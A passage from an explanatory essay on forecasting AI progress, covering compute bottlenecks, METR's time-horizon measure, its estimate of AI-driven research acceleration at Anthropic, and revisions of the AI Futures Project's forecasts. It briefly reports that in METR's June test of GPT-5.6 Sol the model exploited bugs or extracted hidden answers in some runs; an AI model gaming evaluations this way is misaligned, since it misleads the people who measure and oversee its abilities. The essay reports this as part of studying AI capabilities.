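When they added partial automation in the years before full automation, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%. They presumed this was mainly because that version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changed the results, since developers can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. All versions assume that nobody pauses to understand or test the new systems. A company that stopped for a month of safety tests after each generation would progress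 much more slowly.

### Experiments still need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a test uses computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. An essay by Epoch AI turned this into a calculation, using a formula economists developed for factories:

pace = (½ *K*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. The number *ρ* describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If *ρ* is negative, the pace cannot exceed a ceiling of 2^(−1/*ρ*), no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that *ρ* is 0, so it has no ceiling.

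| ρ | Highest possible pace | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 5 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 17 times |
| 0 | No ceiling | 30 times |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

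In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that studies of other industries usually cover periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or smarter. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make use of plentiful labour, and *ρ* appears to be close to 0. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

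These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish a better number. Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0 depends largely on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. But the sceptics dispute the height of the ceiling, and he acknowledges that they could accept a low one.

Davidson's most interesting reply is that better software reduces the computing power needed for the experiments that research depends on. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of the same kind on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only tests close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number wouldn't grow. Davidson points out that the number of such tests the world's computing power could support has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training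 runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet software progress did not slow down.

That evidence is weaker if many improvements depend on scale. Growing training runs would then have raised measured software efficiency even while researchers had fewer chances to experiment at the frontier. With a fixed stock of chips, software efficiency would no longer get this boost from growing training runs. Researchers would also have to judge from small tests which ideas will work in large ones, which is hard when an idea's advantage depends on scale.

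Davidson concluded that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't matter much at first but could stop an explosion after a few orders of magnitude. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. Most of the disagreement is about a number that nobody has measured for AI research.

### More workers or faster workers

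How the labour is divided matters as well. Shulman and Sandberg had argued in 2010 that many researchers can't replace many years if each experiment depends on the last. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by assuming that doubling the number of parallel researchers is worth only about 1.5 times as much as before, whereas doubling everyone's thinking speed is worth the full factor of two. Experiments limit both kinds of gain further, so the same 900-fold increase in labour can produce very different results:

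| How the AI provides 900 times the labour | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 copies for each researcher, at human speed | 8 times |
| 30 copies, each at 30 times human speed | 15 times |
| One copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times |

A training cluster that can run half a million copies is therefore less useful for research than it sounds. Its owners would get more research done with fewer, faster copies, if their chips allowed it. These figures depend on a guessed exponent and on the assumption that extra copies always help at least a little, which would be false if each experiment depended on the result of the one before.

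### What AI agents do at OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The proportional increase was larger for the longer tasks, as one would expect if agents are getting better at keeping a project on track.

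The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose a project consists of equal amounts of both, each success saves all of the human time, and failures add no work. People would still have to do 48% of the original work, so the project would go about twice as fast. Even if agents succeeded at every monitoring task, it would go only 2.7 times as fast, because most of the remaining work is code that agents can't yet write. In practice failures do add work, since somebody has to notice them and clean up.

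OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind these figures, also tracks lines of code, experiments and benchmark results. OpenAI's September report with the same main title (2026) warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. The agents are also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

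### Why productivity is hard to measure

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed developers on similar tasks with and without AI and found that tasks took 19% *longer* with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that a second experiment, with newer tools, had not produced a reliable measurement. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were presumably the ones it helped most. Others ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken. METR thought developers were probably faster than a year before, but it could no longer tell by how much.

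Surveys are easier to run than experiments but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time when METR's experiment had found a slowdown. Both results could be right because the two groups did different work, but METR itself questioned the size of the gains reported in the survey.

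Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research. Thomas Kwa of METR still concluded from this figure, using several standard economic models, that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done (Kwa, 2026). His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagreed with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption may well be wrong, because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be.

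### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then tried to measure directly whether models were improving faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic made the redactions to withhold information that could help its competitors.

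METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published evidence, which comes from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index.

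| Way of measuring | Rate since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that the index understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders have little chance of settling this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could still reflect a single jump, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes differences between the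 best models harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports that caution. It found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed this to reasoning models. People can speed up progress by inventing a better method, without help from AI. But reasoning models probably don't explain all of Anthropic's recent gains, because the first ones appeared in 2024, well inside METR's comparison period.

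Even a doubling surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to what it implies about researchers. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Her reasoning runs as follows:

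1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two to double the total, probably 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty and other causes.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace requires still more labour after a year. That brings the figure to about 10 times.

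Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. A tenfold speedup is as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra stresses that this differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because people on a team slow each other down.

Today's data can't show which side is right about chips, despite the agreement with the staff's figure. Squaring the speed-up assumes that *ρ* is 0. If software progress has become 2.5 times as fast, that gives a 6-fold increase in labour before the third step, while Epoch AI's value of −0.4 gives an 11-fold increase. Both are compatible with an informal report of 12. Only a very strict bottleneck looks doubtful, since a *ρ* of −1 would cap the speed-up at 2, and even that inference is weak because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the year.

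METR's estimate also bears on Davidson and Houlden's range, which has a twofold speed-up in software progress as the low end of what full automation would bring. If Cotra is right, partial automation has already produced that speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So much of the automation is apparently still to come. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, however, software progress has sped up by no more than about 1.6 times, and their low end remains plausible.

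Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

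None of this measures *r*. A laboratory could get a large boost from AI and then continue at the new speed, or slow down as ideas became harder to find. To estimate *r*, one would need to observe several rounds of improvement and separate the effect of better AI from that of new staff and new chips, both of which Anthropic was adding. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is the most relevant finding for estimating *r*, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

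## Forecasting from trends in what AI can do

A forecaster can avoid some of these unknowns by extrapolating what AI systems can do instead of the inputs used to build them. The forecaster chooses a measure of performance and estimates when its trend will reach a level that would count as human-level AI. Better algorithms, extra chips and AI's own contribution to research all affect performance, so the forecaster doesn't have to measure them separately. But the forecaster still has to decide what level counts as human-level, and the trend may speed up or slow down if any of its causes changes.

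Revenue is the simplest example. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, and the same growth rate from that point gives mid-2031. The group preferred to extrapolate abilities. It gave revenue only some weight because earlier fast-growing industries all levelled off and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

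### METR's time horizon

The measure most forecasters extrapolate comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurements.
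2. Each AI model attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, but among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

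METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The table gives the recalculated horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and a later figure for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

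| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

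Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. With the new tasks, METR found a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days, so the measured pace depends partly on which tasks METR includes. GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55% when the tasks changed.

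METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

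Long time horizons are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers.

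Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons much more than it affects their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months. However, METR may have hired stronger professionals for harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

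### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon grows exponentially, the wait is

months to wait = doubling time × log2(horizon required / horizon now)

The required horizon is the hard part. For AI that could take over an AI company's coding, forecasters have required 80% horizons as short as six weeks of work and as long as ten years. An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% one. On METR's original tasks GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is a little over seven hours, or roughly one working day. Starting from eight hours in November 2026, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, gives these dates:

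| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (250 hours) | 5 | February 2028 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 8 | November 2028 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 11.3 | September 2029 | April 2030 | June 2033 |

Raising the requirement from six weeks to ten years delays the date by about two years at the current pace, and by almost four if the doubling time returns to its earlier seven months, which is possible. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, included one trend line that slowed to seven-month doublings by the end of the year, and noted that AI companies concentrate on the coding tasks METR measures. That slowdown had not happened by November.

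Even forecasts for the same year have missed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, a full working week. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, after seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

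A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling reflects an equal improvement in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth in horizons between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024 fell in this easier range. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This weakens claims that AI is "accelerating" in some absolute sense. It matters less for a forecast that names a horizon and a date, but the forecaster still has to assume that the next ten doublings will be about as hard as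 the last ten.

### AI 2027 and the curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group thought 2027 was plausible, but it was not their median forecast. The story drew on a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do the coding work of AI researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as people. The model's median dates fell in 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, got a median of December 2028 from the model but gave 2030 as his own, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

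One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and another 40% to a faster, "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve,

months for *n* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about January 2029, whatever its starting value.

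In June 2025, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a long critique centred on this. The table shows the problem without the model's later adjustments for AI speeding up research.

| 80% horizon at the start | Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
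| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays the superexponential forecast by only eight months. When a reader ran the group's own code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that changes so little with current AI ability depends mostly on the chosen curve. The model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although that figure was among its most influential numbers.

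Titotal also found the arguments for the curve weak. The forecasters had pointed out that horizons had recently grown faster, but many curves fit a recent speed-up, including an exponential that became steeper when companies started training models to act as agents. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If so, models had been improving more slowly inside the companies than their release dates suggested, which is evidence against a speed-up.

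Lifland checked the critique before publication. He disagreed with much of titotal's general approach but accepted several points, agreed to drop the argument about release dates and added uncertainty to the 10% figure. The group kept its main reason for a superexponential curve, which is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite. This is a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if AI surpasses people. It doesn't show that growth was already faster than exponential in 2025, or by how much, and the forecast dates depend on both.

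Early evidence seemed to favour the critics. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but that models were well short of the 8-hour horizon he had thought possible by then. A commenter on a thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that on the superexponential line the 80% horizon would be four hours at the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. But models passed three hours in April 2026, so the line was only about half a year early. That error is too small to rule out the curve, though the recent growth also fits titotal's alternative, a steeper exponential.

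### A model in three stages

AI Futures Project replaced its old model in December 2025. The new model projects the growth of effective compute, then uses METR's trend to estimate how much it would take to automate coding. It then models how automation speeds up further research. The process is divided into stages by milestone.

| Stage | Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated coder | Can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its coding staff |
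| Automating research judgment | Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research and make human researchers obsolete |
| Acceleration | Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Acceleration | Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Acceleration | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

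Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter version of human-level AI, and the last milestone is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Later posts define the first two milestones by what a company would prefer. For example, a company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Its engineers could still be contributing a great deal at that point, so this definition is easier to meet than one that requires full replacement.

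Uncertainty about software affects every stage of the forecast. In the first stage, the forecaster has to guess what horizon is enough to automate coding and whether later doublings will get easier. The next stage depends on what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The forecaster needs to know how good AI's taste will be when coding is automated, how fast it will improve, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments will slow research. In the last stage, progress accelerates without extra hardware only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This is the same comparison as in *r*, with taste in place of the number of copies.

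The model runs many simulations with different values for these quantities. Only some of the values come from data, and the rest are the forecasters' intuitions. In some simulations superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in less than three. His forecast for the automated coder was also spread out, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, a median in 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

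### Three revisions in a year

The December model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than its predecessor's. This change came more from correcting the old model than from new data. The old model had assumed that partly automated research would already be speeding up progress considerably.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from 2032 to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. They did so mainly because METR's new task set and several strong new models persuaded them that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the 80% horizon he required from three years of work to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

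In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

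Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Like METR, they credited AI with 80% of it, and they inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
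| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

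The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff reported. If the speed-up were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be about 1.2-fold and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

### What a 4% surprise means

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% in the August version of the model. Such an unlikely result should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a reader had thought it 80% likely that the model's ranges were about right, and 20% likely that they should have been wide enough to give such a speed-up a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, the first explanation now has a weight of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and the second 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the reader should think it about 65% likely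 that the ranges were too narrow.

The surprise came less than three months after the forecast, too soon for AI research to have changed completely. Much of the error was probably in the estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in August, which no outsider had measured. The group's ranges were too confident about the present as well as the future. In December, the group had revised the same part of its model, the speed-up from partial automation, downwards, which produced its later dates.

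The new estimate was so unlikely under the model that the last row of the table is also hard to trust. Lifland and colleagues got February 2027 by keeping the model's existing ranges and discarding every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations remain. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those simulations have the same fault. The date moved later when they also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations are easier to check. All but Davidson's leave out any further acceleration from automation, so those dates could be too late if the trends are real.

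### From benchmarks to real work

Every version of these forecasts assumes that success on METR's tasks is evidence of success at real research. METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends, but METR expects horizon lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

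Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR publicised the wrong result. METR's original paper rated its tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a test. On the messier half, no model at the time had a success rate above 30%. This is a fair criticism of how people read the graph, but a low score in 2025 is weak evidence about how quickly scores will rise.

The November update tested judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The best models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this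 kind to extrapolate a trend.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. Because the index misses this difference, it is a doubtful guide to when AI will replace a research team. Epoch AI had also found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

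Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 9 and 16 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's graph were 33 and 41 times higher. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail those on METR's tasks by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. If the ratio grew, the delay would be longer. However, performance on real work is improving too, as the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October.

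Other forecasters still expect much later dates. The LEAP experts' median for artificial general intelligence was 2050, if it arrives this century. They answered before METR's estimate for Anthropic, and their question covered far more than AI research, which is all a superhuman AI researcher has to do. But Lifland and colleagues also think AI that can do all white-collar work may well arrive before 2028, so the definitions explain only part of the difference. Most of the difference depends on whether AI can learn research judgment as quickly as it learned to code, and whether automated researchers could then supply the abilities AI still lacks.
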